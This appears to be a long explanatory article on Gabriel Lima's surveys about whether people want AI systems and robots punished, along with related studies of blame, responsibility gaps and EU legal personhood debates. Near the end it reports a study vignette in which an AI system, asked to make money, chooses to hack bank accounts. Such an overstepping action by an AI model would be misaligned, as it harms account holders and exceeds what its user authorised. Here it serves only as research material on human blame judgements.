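# Gabriel Lima's studies of whether people want AI systems punished

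## What question were these studies meant to answer?

Gabriel Lima and his colleagues have found in surveys that people want AI systems and robots punished when they cause serious harm. The same people doubt that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserve, and they oppose granting the machines the property and physical independence that a penalty would require.

Lima works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and judge computer systems. He earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at KAIST, a university in South Korea, where he worked with the data scientist Meeyoung Cha. Since September 2023 he has been a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany. On his website, he says he aims to bring public opinion into the ethical, social and legal debates about AI.

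In his curriculum vitae, Lima (2025) says his research on punishment and blame aims to find out whom people consider responsible when AI causes harm, so that policymakers can reduce conflicts between popular expectations and the rules for AI. The work began with a short conference paper, Lima, Cha and colleagues' *Will Punishing Robots Become Imperative in the Future?* (2020), which introduced the term "punishment gap" for the public's demand to punish machines that nobody can feasibly punish. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha's *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (May 2021) examined how people assign responsibility when AI takes part in bail decisions. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (November 2021), by Lima, Cha, Chihyung Jeon and Kyung Sin Park, is the main account of the punishment survey. Two papers followed in 2023, one on what shapes people's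 reactions to algorithmic harm and one on who they think should pay damages for it.

The 2020 paper and the November 2021 paper use the same survey of 3,315 people in the United States, so they are not independent evidence. The later paper does add a replication with 244 people, whom the researchers chose to match the population more closely.

### Harm with nobody to answer for it

The philosophical problem behind the surveys goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the idea that a person can fairly be held responsible for an action only if she had control over it, which means she knew the relevant facts and was free to choose among alternatives based on them.

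This is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, so the operator can predict and control it and is responsible for the results. If the device departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

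Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement, because their behaviour depends on what happens to them after they leave the factory. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules, so engineers can find out what it will do only by testing it. Prediction is even harder with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Such a system often keeps learning while in use, so it changes after it has been tested, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns from them. The manufacturer can then no longer foresee particular actions, and the operator cannot control them. When one of those actions does harm, there may be no human who had enough foresight and control to be fairly blamed. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

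One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Suppose it reports cancer in a healthy patient, who then goes through weeks of fear and expense. The designers chose the less dangerous kind of error, which was the best anyone could do. No senior doctor checked the result, but the program is meant for places that don't have one. On Matthias's account, it would be unjust to blame anyone.

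The example does not fit the theory neatly, because the designers knew that false alarms would happen but could not know which patients would get them. Matthias touches on this in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well machines perform does not rule out errors and so does not answer the question of responsibility. A reader who thinks that people should answer for risks they knowingly create will not be satisfied by this.

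Matthias also concedes that societies already accept some harm that is nobody's fault. When a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician, and the public bears the cost. Insurance and taxes spread many losses this way. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common in areas of life where people expect someone to be held responsible.

### Why compensation may not be enough

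Insurance can compensate a victim, but it can't satisfy someone who wants to see a wrongdoer suffer. John Danaher based his argument in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) on this difference. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian causes the injury, deserves blame for it, owes compensation and may go to prison. When a highly autonomous robot causes the injury, there may be no one who deserves blame, because the robot lacks the necessary mental capacities and its makers may have been too far removed from what it did.

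Danaher thought the compensation side of this problem was fairly easy to solve. Lawmakers can impose strict liability, under which a party must pay even if it was not at fault, or set up a common fund for victims. These solutions don't work for retribution. On the retributive view, people should be punished only as much as they deserve, which depends on how culpable they were, and naming someone in advance to take the punishment would not make that person culpable.

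His argument runs as follows:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look for someone to blame and punish, either that agent or whoever is responsible for it.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more such outcomes.
3. People will therefore try to blame robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.
4. Neither the robots nor those humans will be fitting targets for this kind of blame.
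5. If people are looking for a fitting target and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore open a retribution gap.

The claim that robots and their makers are unfit for blame is mainly a moral one, and an opinion poll could not confirm or refute it. Danaher supports it by arguing that robots probably lack the beliefs and intentions that culpability requires. He adds that programmers neither intend nor recklessly risk behaviour they could not expect, and that when a large team builds a robot, any remaining blame is spread thinly across many people. He argues that blaming the makers gets harder to justify as robots become more autonomous, not that it is always wrong.

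The opening premise is a claim about psychology. Danaher supports it with evidence that people readily see agency behind events, that every known society punishes, and that people in experiments will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people tend to base punishment on how bad the act was and how blameworthy the actor was, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. Most of this evidence concerns how people treat one another. Lima and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was still an open question whether people are also retributive towards machines. A survey can help to answer that question. For example, a researcher can describe a robot that kills a patient and ask how much the robot, its owner and its programmer should each be punished.

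Danaher expected people to blame the manufacturers and programmers more than the robot. He also considered whether the gap might disappear if people could relieve their anger by attacking the robot, much as a hotel owner in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* beats his broken-down car with a branch. He doubted that this would work, and suspected that people who did blame a robot would be left unsatisfied. Researchers therefore need to ask people both whether they want machines punished and whether they think the punishment would achieve anything. Lima's survey included both questions.

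### The proposal for electronic persons

The surveys also have a background in European politics. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), whose reasoning is close to Matthias's. The Parliament wrote that existing liability rules cover damage that can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but that they would not identify anyone who must pay where a robot can make autonomous decisions. It therefore asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several remedies, including "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", in the wording given by Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*.

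A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties of its own. Companies are legal persons, which is why a customer can sue a company and not only its directors. Under electronic legal personhood, a robot or AI system could also bear duties and liability itself. An early draft referred to electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations". Lima, Jeon and colleagues (2020) report in *Explaining the Punishment Gap of AI and Robots*, a longer write-up of the same survey, that the Parliament removed the reference to rights after experts and industry objected.

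The Parliament had civil liability in mind. Civil law compensates people for harm caused by others, while criminal law punishes offences. A legal person can be subject to one and not the other, so requiring a robot to pay damages would not in itself make it capable of committing a crime.

The two also differ in the mental state they require of a defendant. To convict someone of a serious crime, a court must normally find *mens rea*, a guilty mind, meaning that the defendant intended the harm or was at least reckless or grossly negligent about it. Civil liability often depends only on whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm, and strict liability does not require even that. An animal's owner, for example, may have to pay for harm it caused even if the owner did nothing wrong. If machines have no beliefs or intentions, criminal liability is therefore much harder to establish than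 civil liability. Lima and his co-authors nevertheless used the word "punishment" for both. This makes their results harder to interpret, because a participant who wants a robot "punished" could be thinking of a fine, of scrapping the machine, or of nothing specific.

The European Parliament did not pursue the idea. In October 2020 it voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for a new resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The resolution states that AI systems do not need legal personality, since the law can instead hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. Some legal scholars objected, including Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*. Lima's team had collected most of its answers in July and August 2019, before the Parliament's vote.

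### What a punishment is for, and what it needs

Much of the scholarly opposition to electronic personhood is based on the claim that nobody can punish a machine. To find out whether the public agrees, Lima and his co-authors broke this claim into parts they could ask survey participants about.

Lima's studies use three functions of punishment from the legal literature. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, deterrence discourages offences, and reform changes wrongdoers so that they do not reoffend. Opponents of personhood for AI argue that punishing a machine cannot achieve the first two, because a machine that feels nothing cannot suffer for what it did, and the threat of a penalty cannot deter a system with no interests to protect. Their case against reform is weaker because engineers can retrain or reprogram a faulty system, though a software repair may not count as punishment.

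The team also named two preconditions for liability. For civil liability, a robot must have assets, because otherwise it cannot compensate anyone. For criminal liability, it must have physical independence, which Lima, Jeon and colleagues first described to participants as independence that would make a machine open to punishment through its energy supply or its chips. Neither precondition is quite a rule of law. A court can find a penniless person liable, for example, even if the victim is never paid. But a penalty has no practical effect on something with neither property nor liberty.

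Opponents add that such a penalty could hurt victims. If a company could pass its liability to a robot with no money, the company would escape liability and the victim would get nothing. These critics call such a robot a liability shield. Supporters reply that lawmakers could give machines assets or insurance, as they allowed companies to own property. They also hope that a machine with something to lose would behave more safely. This dispute is only about personhood that makes machines liable for harm. Some philosophers would give AI systems legal standing to protect the systems themselves, and the difficulty of punishing a machine is not an objection to that.

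### Why ask the public?

A survey can't settle these legal and philosophical disputes, but public opinion still matters, partly for a reason given in Danaher's paper. He cites legal theorists who hold that people lose trust in a legal system that strays too far from their sense of justice, and may then take matters into their own hands. If people feel that someone must be punished for a death that a robot caused, and the courts find no one to blame, respect for the law could suffer. Critics of these theorists reply that ideas about punishment vary between cultures and can change, so the public might get used to harm without a culprit.

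Lima and his co-authors give a similar reason in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They argue that when legal responsibility differs too much from what ordinary people mean by responsibility, the law becomes unfamiliar to the people it should govern and risks existing only on paper. Lawmakers who know where popular judgement and legal doctrine differ can at least prepare for the conflict.

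In 2020 the team had put the point more strongly, writing that the punishment of AI and robots "might become imperative" because people want it. In the 2021 paper they were more careful, treating public opinion as information for policymakers and as one consideration in a political decision. They cited with approval the view that the law should not adopt popular attitudes wholesale, because some are irrational or harmful. Lima and his co-authors also declined to argue that the responsibility gap or the retribution gap is real. They set out to learn how people react when machines do harm, and left open how far the law should follow those reactions.

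## Do people want AI punished, and do they think it would work?

Most of the evidence comes from *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. About six in ten participants who judged a machine wanted it punished at least a little, though most doubted that punishment would work.

### How the survey worked

Lima and his co-authors recruited the survey's 3,315 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They wrote four vignettes, or short cases, set in medicine and war. Each described a harmful act for which a court would normally hold a human liable. The February 2021 draft of *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* cites medication errors that led to manslaughter charges and a delayed diagnosis that left a patient with brain damage, and the vignettes appear to be based on real cases like these.

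Each participant read one vignette. The agent in it was an AI program, a robot or a human, and the text described it as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". The researchers assigned these versions at random, so differences between the groups' average answers should come from the version rather than from who read it.

Participants whose vignette featured a machine answered some general questions before reading about any harm. These covered the three functions of punishment and the two preconditions, but the wording matched the functions only loosely. For deterrence, the researchers asked whether the machine was susceptible to punishment, and for retribution, whether it could suffer. For reform, they asked whether it could learn from its mistakes, without mentioning punishment.

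After reading the vignette, participants rated how responsible the agent was, how aware it was of its actions and how much punishment it deserved. They answered "not at all" (0), "little" (1), "some" (2) or "much" (3). They rated the agent's associates, such as its manufacturer, owner, programmer and supervisor, in the same way.

Participants whose vignette featured a human skipped the general questions. This makes the comparison a little harder to interpret, because only those who judged machines had just considered whether punishment could work.

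### How much punishment people chose

Participants gave machines a moderate amount of punishment and humans a good deal more. These are the averages on the scale from 0 to 3:

| | AI systems and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

The researchers compared the effects of agent type and autonomy (whether the agent had a supervisor) using partial eta squared. This is the variation in scores associated with one factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that nothing in the design explains. A value of 0 means the factor had no effect. For punishment, the value was 0.16 for agent type and 0.01 for autonomy. (The article's other statistics imply about 0.19 for agent type, which does not change the comparison.) Participants punished AI programs and robots almost equally, so nearly all of the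 effect of agent type is the difference between humans and machines.

When the machine was fully autonomous, participants punished its manufacturer, owner and programmer more and its supervisor less. Matthias and Danaher, by contrast, had argued that blaming a machine's makers becomes harder to justify as the machine becomes more autonomous. Participants also gave each of these four associates about 0.4 to 0.5 points more punishment than they gave the machine, so on average they did not treat punishing the machine as a substitute for punishing people.

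The average of 1.42 doesn't show how divided participants were. The draft of *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that 38.7% chose no punishment for the machine, 31.3% chose the maximum, and only 30% chose one of the two answers in between. Although 61% wanted some punishment, no punishment was the most common answer.

The sample was not typical of the country. Women made up 56% of it, 73% of participants were between 25 and 49, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 47% to 28%. To address this, the researchers ran the replication in February 2020 with 244 participants from Prolific, another recruitment site, who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Of these, 44% chose no punishment and 31% the maximum, so the majority in favour of some punishment was smaller than in the main survey. Average punishment did not differ significantly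 between the two, although a sample of 244 could easily miss a small difference.

Two-thirds of participants in the main survey thought the machine had no awareness at all of what it was doing. To explain why people might punish it anyway, the researchers' draft cites the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who holds that people respond first to who caused a harm and only then to what that agent intended. A machine can cause harm without intending it, so on this account people would punish it to some extent, but less than they would punish a human.

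The survey did not test that explanation. The published article includes a mediation analysis, which estimates how far one factor affects another through a third, in this case awareness, but it only compares AI programs with robots. Participants rated robots as slightly less aware than AI programs, and this difference was associated with slightly less responsibility and punishment. Because the analysis left out humans, it cannot explain why participants punished them a full point more than machines. There was also little difference to explain between AI programs and robots, whose average punishment differed by only about 0.05 points.

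### Whether they thought it would work

Participants gave their views on the functions and preconditions of punishment on a scale from −2 to +2, where negative numbers mean disagreement. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each view and how much punishment participants later chose for the machine.

| View of the machine | Average | Number who answered | Correlation with punishment |
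|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment would achieve retribution | −0.89 | 1,711 | 0.28 |
| Punishment would deter it | −0.75 | 1,711 | 0.34 |
| It can reform | +0.55 | 1,711 | −0.02 |
| It should be able to hold assets | −0.96 | 1,935 | 0.11 |
| It should have physical independence | −0.55 | 224 | 0.21 |

People were most opposed to letting machines own assets. Few people answered the question about physical independence, so that result is less precise, but it is still significantly below zero. Reform was the only function that participants, on average, thought punishing a machine could fulfil. Their views hardly depended on whether the machine was an AI program or a robot, or on whether it had a supervisor.

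People who thought punishment would deter a machine tended to punish it more, but the link was modest. The correlation was 0.34, and squaring it shows that beliefs about deterrence account for roughly 12% of the variation in punishment. Beliefs about retribution account for about 8%. These shares can't simply be added, because people who held one belief may often have held the other. Most of the variation must have had other sources, including the imprecision of measuring an attitude with a single question.

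Lima and his co-authors infer that officials or designers could change how much people want to punish machines by explaining that punishment would not work. They add that future research should test cause and effect, which is necessary because a correlation cannot establish that changing people's belief about whether punishment works would change their desire for it. For example, dislike of machines may lead some people both to want them punished and to hope that the punishment will hurt.

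The researchers also suggest that reform "may be the crucial component" of the desire to punish. The near-zero correlation counts against this. If people punished machines to reform them, those who thought machines could learn should have wanted more punishment than those who thought otherwise, but they didn't. With 1,711 participants, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.03. In the draft, the researchers had concluded that beliefs about re-education did not play a strong role.

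The suggestion could still be right in another form. The reform question was about learning, and someone may believe that engineers can correct a machine without punishing it. To find out whether people punish machines to improve them, researchers would have to ask people whether punishing a machine would itself improve it.

### Do these views contradict each other?

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* describes the result as a contradiction because people want to punish machines although they think it would be neither feasible nor successful. But averages can show this pattern even if no individual holds both views. For example, some participants might have wanted punishment and thought it would work, while a larger number wanted none and thought it would fail. The averages would then show some desire for punishment and a good deal of doubt that it would work.

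This explains only part of the result. The people who punished machines were less sceptical than those who did not, but when the researchers looked at them separately, they too were on average doubtful about deterrence and retribution, and most were pessimistic. Many people therefore held both views, although a minority of those who punished may have thought it would work.

The researchers also considered whether the survey's design had produced the conflict. Participants might have tried to make their answers agree, for example by choosing little punishment after saying it would be useless. The researchers point out that this would make people look more consistent than they are, so it cannot have created the conflict. But it could have inflated the correlations with deterrence and retribution.

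Their reply does not address the possibility that the survey itself may have led some participants to choose punishment. Before reaching the vignette, participants had answered several questions that treated punishing a machine as a real possibility. Three of the four answers they could then choose gave the machine some punishment, and none allowed them to say that the question made no sense. Some of those who chose "little" may have had no firm wish to punish anything.

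Even someone who firmly held both views would not be contradicting herself if there were reasons to punish besides deterrence, retribution and reform. Lima and his co-authors mention some. Punishing a machine might teach humans that an act is wrong without making a human suffer. People may also want the world to be morally coherent, and so judge whatever caused a terrible outcome to be as bad as the outcome.

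Punishment can also express condemnation. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, quote the philosopher David Shoemaker's remark that punishment "expresses our disappointment or anger". A court could order a robot destroyed to declare that the victim had been wronged, even if the robot felt nothing. The survey questions about deterrence and retribution concerned the effect on the machine, so a participant who wanted to express condemnation, or to warn the makers of other machines, could consistently have answered no to both and still chosen the maximum punishment. The researchers did not ask about these motives, so the survey cannot show how common they are.

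People can also refuse machines assets or independence without ruling out every kind of punishment. A robot without money can't pay a fine, but its owner can still scrap it. The researchers mention a "robot death penalty", but they did not tell participants what punishment would involve. Their results are better evidence that people want something the law can't readily provide than that people contradict themselves.

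It is also unclear how settled these views were. Half of the participants finished the survey in under four minutes and 40 seconds. The vignettes left out much of the background a court would consider, as the researchers acknowledge, and did not show what the machine looked like. Participants knew nobody would act on their answers. They answered in 2019 and early 2020, before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people had talked to an AI system that could discuss its own mistakes.

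### Other experiments on punishing machines

Lee and her colleagues studied what happens when a robot admits to wrongdoing. A small humanoid robot told participants that it had seen a runaway train carrying four miners. The robot could have diverted the train onto a side track, where one miner would have died, but it did nothing and the four died. It reported this flatly to half of the participants, while for the others it lowered its head and said it felt guilty and ashamed. An American group of 108 and a Dutch group of 106 watched the robot on video, and another 106 people met it in a laboratory in the Netherlands.

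Lee and colleagues conclude that people online were willing to punish the robot, but that people in the laboratory neither blamed nor punished it. Their figures support a weaker claim. On a scale from 1 to 7, average punishment for the deaths was only 2.64 among the Americans online and 2.18 among the Dutch. Average blame was higher in both groups, at 3.13 and 2.59, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

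The contrast between punishment and blame comes from statistical models in which the researchers tried to predict each participant's ratings from how well they believed the robot could think and feel. Online, these beliefs helped to predict punishment but not blame, though among the Dutch participants the result for punishment only just reached statistical significance. In the laboratory, they predicted neither. People there may still have punished the robot, but their beliefs about its mind did not explain who punished it more.

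In the laboratory, participants who became angrier during the session tended to want more punishment (a correlation of 0.35), as did those who became more disgusted (0.40). These links are about as strong as the link with deterrence in Lima's survey, and they are consistent with the idea that punishment expresses anger. They are tentative because the researchers found them while exploring many emotions at once.

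Punishing a machine may not do much to restore people's sense of justice. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment*, found that people punished machines for wrongdoing but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than after punishing a human. Later experiments in the series replicated only some of these findings. Eng and Yam also tested two possible reasons for the lower satisfaction, that punishment communicates nothing to a machine and that it fails as retribution. Lima and his co-authors cite legal scholars who claim that punishing AI could give victims psychological satisfaction, and Eng and Yam's main result counts against that claim. It also suggests that Lima's participants were right to have doubts about punishing AI as retribution.

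In an experiment by other researchers, reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend points worth money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after taking advice. They considered selfish people who had followed an AI system's advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but punished both equally. This shows that people's stated views on responsibility can be a poor guide to how they punish when punishing costs them money. It does not show that anyone would pay to punish a machine, because participants could punish only humans.

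In a 2026 conference abstract, *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, Merz and Terrucha describe a game in which a human or an AI system makes a decision that can turn out fairly or unfairly, whatever the intention behind it. In their preliminary results, punishment depended mainly on the outcome. Intentions had only a slight effect when the decision-maker was human, and when the outcome was unintended, punishment did not differ significantly between humans and AI systems. If these results hold up, they would help explain why Lima's participants punished machines they thought had no awareness.

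The willingness to hold machines responsible extends beyond the United States. In *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, and found considerable willingness to hold the weapon morally responsible.

Researchers disagree more about whether people are easier on machines than on humans. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, using vignettes about driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, and in the two studies that tested this, the difference was the same for humans and machines. Lima's participants, by contrast, punished humans far more than machines. The results may differ because Meier and colleagues measured blame, and people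 may find a machine as much at fault as a human but see less point in punishing it.

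## Do people hold AI responsible in the way they hold humans responsible?

Calling someone responsible can mean more than that they deserve blame or punishment. A judge is responsible for bail decisions because they are her job, and she may also be responsible for a bad one in the sense that she deserves blame. In two experiments on bail, Lima and colleagues asked about these meanings separately. Participants blamed AI programs about as little as they blamed human judges, but thought the humans had more authority, more skill and more of a duty to get the decision right. In later experiments about a deliberate crime, people blamed humans more than AI systems for the same act.

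### How the bail experiments worked

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that US courts use to help decide bail and sentencing. It rates each defendant's risk of reoffending or failing to appear in court from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest. The news organisation ProPublica published data on 7,214 defendants whom COMPAS had assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Lima and colleagues treated a score of 5 or less as a recommendation to grant bail and a higher score as a recommendation to deny it. They randomly selected 100 of the cases, evenly balanced between the two recommendations and between defendants who did and did not reoffend.

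The researchers ran two experiments with US residents. In one, 200 people evaluated an AI program or a human who advised an early-career judge, and the judge always followed the advice. In the other, 194 people evaluated an AI program or a human judge who made the decision alone, although no court was letting a program do this.

Each participant read eight vignettes, four about an AI program and four about a human, covering every combination of agent, recommendation and outcome. Unlike in the punishment survey, the same people judged both kinds of agent.

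One vignette described a 27-year-old man charged with criminal damage of less than $1,000, a misdemeanour. An AI program advised the judge to grant bail, the judge did so, and the man reoffended. Participants rated statements about the program from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). A participant could, without contradiction, agree that the program's advice had led to the new offence, deny that anyone should blame the program, and still insist that it justify the advice.

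The statements covered eight notions of responsibility from philosophy and psychology, with blame and praise counted as one. The table gives the wording about preventing crime, but other participants saw statements about protecting the defendant's rights. The last two columns show how much more strongly participants agreed when the agent was human, after the researchers adjusted for the details of the case and the participant's attitude to AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

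| Notion | Statement | Human minus AI, deciding | Human minus AI, advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: being in charge | "The AI program has the authority to prevent further offenses." | 0.885* | 0.753* |
| Power: having the necessary skills | "The AI program has the skills needed to prevent further offenses." | 0.799* | 0.649* |
| Task: having the job of doing something | "It is the AI program's task to prevent further offenses." | 0.282* | 0.334* |
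| Obligation: having to see that it gets done | "The AI program should ensure that no further offense is committed." | 0.206* | 0.279* |
| Answerability: owing others one's reasons | "The AI program should justify their decision." | −0.023 | 0.168* |
| Cause: having brought about the outcome | "The AI program's decision led to the occurrence of the reoffense." | 0.086 | 0.115 |
| Blame: deserving criticism for a bad outcome | "The AI program should be blamed for the failure to prevent the reoffense." | 0.026 | 0.107 |
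| Praise: deserving credit for a good outcome | "The AI program should be praised for the prevention of the reoffense." | 0.461* | 0.128 |
| Liability: owing compensation | "The AI program should compensate those harmed by the reoffense." | −0.054 | 0.122 |

### Similar blame, different duties

Participants thought human judges had much more authority and skill than AI programs, and somewhat more of a duty to carry out the task or see that it was done. Such a duty is called forward-looking responsibility because it concerns what should happen. The researchers found no significant difference between judges and AI programs in blame or liability, which are backward-looking because they concern what has already happened.

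Participants agreed most strongly that the agent should justify its decision or advice. They expected this of AI and human decision-makers alike, and only slightly less of AI advisers than of human ones. Lima and colleagues argue that this supports building AI systems that can explain themselves.

The result for blame does not show that people blame AI systems and humans equally. Showing that would have required an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance, and the researchers did not report one. Blame and liability drew the least agreement of all the notions, whether the agent was human or not, and when people hardly blame anyone there is little room for a difference to appear. The experiments were also fairly small. The smallest difference that reached significance in either was 0.168 points, and the blame and liability statements appeared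 with only some of the vignettes, which made those estimates less precise.

In the experiment on decision-makers, blame depended far more on the decision than on whether an AI program or a human made it. Participants gave 1.128 points less blame for denying bail than for granting it, while replacing an AI program with a human changed blame by only 0.026 points.

Lima and colleagues explain the similar blame with the path model, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues proposed in 2014. According to this model, people who notice that someone has broken a norm ask a series of questions:

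1. Did the agent cause the event? If not, they assign little or no blame.
2. Did the agent act intentionally? If so, blame depends on the agent's reasons.
3. If the act was unintentional, should the agent have prevented the event, and could it have done so? Blame depends on both answers.

Participants saw AI programs and humans as causing the outcome to a similar degree, which would explain why they blamed them similarly. But this explanation uses only the first step of the model. A judge who releases someone does not intend him to reoffend, so the third step, in which people consider what the agent should have prevented, should also apply. Participants thought human judges had a stronger obligation and much more skill, so the model seems to predict more blame for humans. Perhaps participants saw so little wrongdoing in these cases that they never reached the third step.

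Participants praised human decision-makers more than AI programs. Lima and colleagues suggest that praising a machine may seem pointless because it has no mind to appreciate the praise. Blaming a machine would seem pointless for the same reason, but they argue that people's strong impulse to blame when harm occurs could override such doubts. The experiments did not test this explanation.

### Why did people punish AI less than humans?

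Participants in the larger survey chose less punishment for machines. The bail results don't contradict this, because the two studies used different questions about different cases.

Liability, which the researchers defined as a duty to compensate, was the closest the bail study came to asking about punishment. A participant might want a negligent doctor to go to prison but see no reason for a judge to pay the victim of a crime that someone else committed. Lima and colleagues point out that preventing crime depends on many people besides the judge, and that at least 21 US states paid nothing to people they had wrongly imprisoned. Participants may not have expected anyone to pay, or may have expected the government to.

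The stakes and the degree of fault also differed. The punishment survey described harmful acts, but many of the bail decisions involved no obvious misconduct, since even a careful judge will sometimes release a person who goes on to reoffend. People can assign a great deal of blame and punishment to a human who has clearly done wrong, which leaves more room for a machine to receive less than a human would.

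### What changes how much people blame an AI system?

Participants in the bail experiments wanted AI programs to justify their decisions, but explanations may not affect who gets the blame. Some scholars expect that they will, because explanations should make it easier to hold the humans behind a system responsible. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested this idea in three studies with 1,153 people.

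In the first study, 209 participants read about Taylor, a junior software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The system gave no explanation, said she lacked the necessary experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved, from 0 (none at all) to 6 (extreme).

The second study, with 406 participants, was set in a hospital emergency room. Taylor had suffered nausea and discomfort in her left arm for three days, which can be signs of a heart attack, but an AI system classified her as non-critical. Depending on the version of the story, the system gave no reason, or gave as its reason that she had no pre-existing conditions or that she was a woman. After eight hours, she either saw a doctor and received medication or died of a heart attack. The third study,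 with 538 participants, added cases of kidney failure and of discrimination against African American patients, because the researchers wanted examples closer to real medical practice. Doctors have used race as a variable in decisions about kidney disease.

An ordinary explanation, such as a lack of experience, did not significantly change how much people blamed anyone compared with no explanation, but a discriminatory one did. The following table shows the change in average blame when the system gave a discriminatory explanation instead of none.

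| Who received the blame | Hiring | Emergency room | Emergency room, wider range of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Developer | +1.74 | +0.70 | +1.00 |
| User (the company or hospital) | +1.16 | +0.32 | +0.28 |

The researchers reached the same conclusion in a meta-analysis of the three studies. Discrimination affected blame of the developer most, blame of the user less, and blame of the AI system hardly at all. Lima and colleagues suggest that people do not think a machine has the kind of mind needed to be prejudiced. If so, people would treat an unfair decision as evidence about whoever built or chose the system.

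People seem to have reacted to the AI system's part in a death, even though they did not react to its discrimination. In the third study, the patient's death raised blame of the AI system by 0.80 points, from 2.74 to 3.54. Blame of the hospital rose by nearly the same amount (0.82), and blame of the developer rose by less (0.45). In the second study, harm also raised blame of the AI system more than blame of the developer. The researchers conclude that harm, like unfairness, had little or no effect on blame of the AI system, but these figures make that hard to accept for harm.

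Consistent with the bail results, participants in these studies held developers and users more responsible than the AI system for ensuring that the decision was correct, whatever the explanation. In the hiring study, for example, the averages were 4.10 for the developer, 4.03 for the company and 2.66 for the AI system.

### Can a machine be a fitting target for blame?

Participants varied widely in how much they blamed the AI system, and their written reasons suggest why. Some wrote that the system had made the judgement and was to blame. Others wrote that nobody can blame software, or that the system only did what its programmers told it to. Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons of 993 participants into categories and compared them with the ratings. People who pointed to the machine's own role blamed it 1.77 points more than people who did not, after the researchers adjusted for the other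 kinds of reasons and the details of the case. Those who rejected blaming machines blamed it 1.36 points less, and those who stressed its programming 1.02 points less.

These reasons, together with the details of the case, accounted for about 44% of the variation in how much people blamed the AI system. The details alone accounted for 3%. Lima and colleagues conclude that how much people blame an AI system depends mainly on whether they think it is appropriate to blame a machine.

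That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the 44% suggests. The researchers asked participants to explain their ratings after choosing them. Someone who has just given an AI system no blame may write that software cannot be blamed simply to defend that rating. One category of reasons even included statements that the system was to blame, which only restate the rating, so the reasons and ratings were bound to agree to some extent.

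The researchers expected that making an AI system seem more autonomous would lead people to blame it more. To test this in the third study, they told some participants that the system had learned how to prioritise patients without explicit rules from its developers. The statement hardly changed how autonomous people thought the system was and did not significantly affect blame, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Their conclusion therefore rests on correlations and on what participants wrote about themselves. A more convincing description of autonomy might still have changed how much people blamed the system.

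Participants who pointed to the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did, and blamed the user about as much.

### When a human and an AI system do the same thing

The 2023 studies did not include a human who made the same decision as the AI system. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) made that comparison by swapping the roles of a human and an AI system in a story about hacked bank accounts. In the original story, a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system chose to do it by hacking. In the swapped version, the AI system made the request and the human chose to hack.

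On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI hacker an average of 74 points of blame and the human hacker 94. The gap was wider when the request itself specified hacking, with the AI system receiving 47 points and the human 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to refuse an order.

The researchers recruited the groups for the two versions separately, and the people who read the swapped version were about seven years older on average. This could account for some of the difference, though probably not for 40 points. The results are better evidence than the bail study that people blame humans more than AI systems for the same wrongdoing, at least when it is deliberate. They also show that people can blame an AI system heavily. When the user had only asked for money, participants blamed the AI system more than the user (74 against 50).

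### How people divide responsibility in a team

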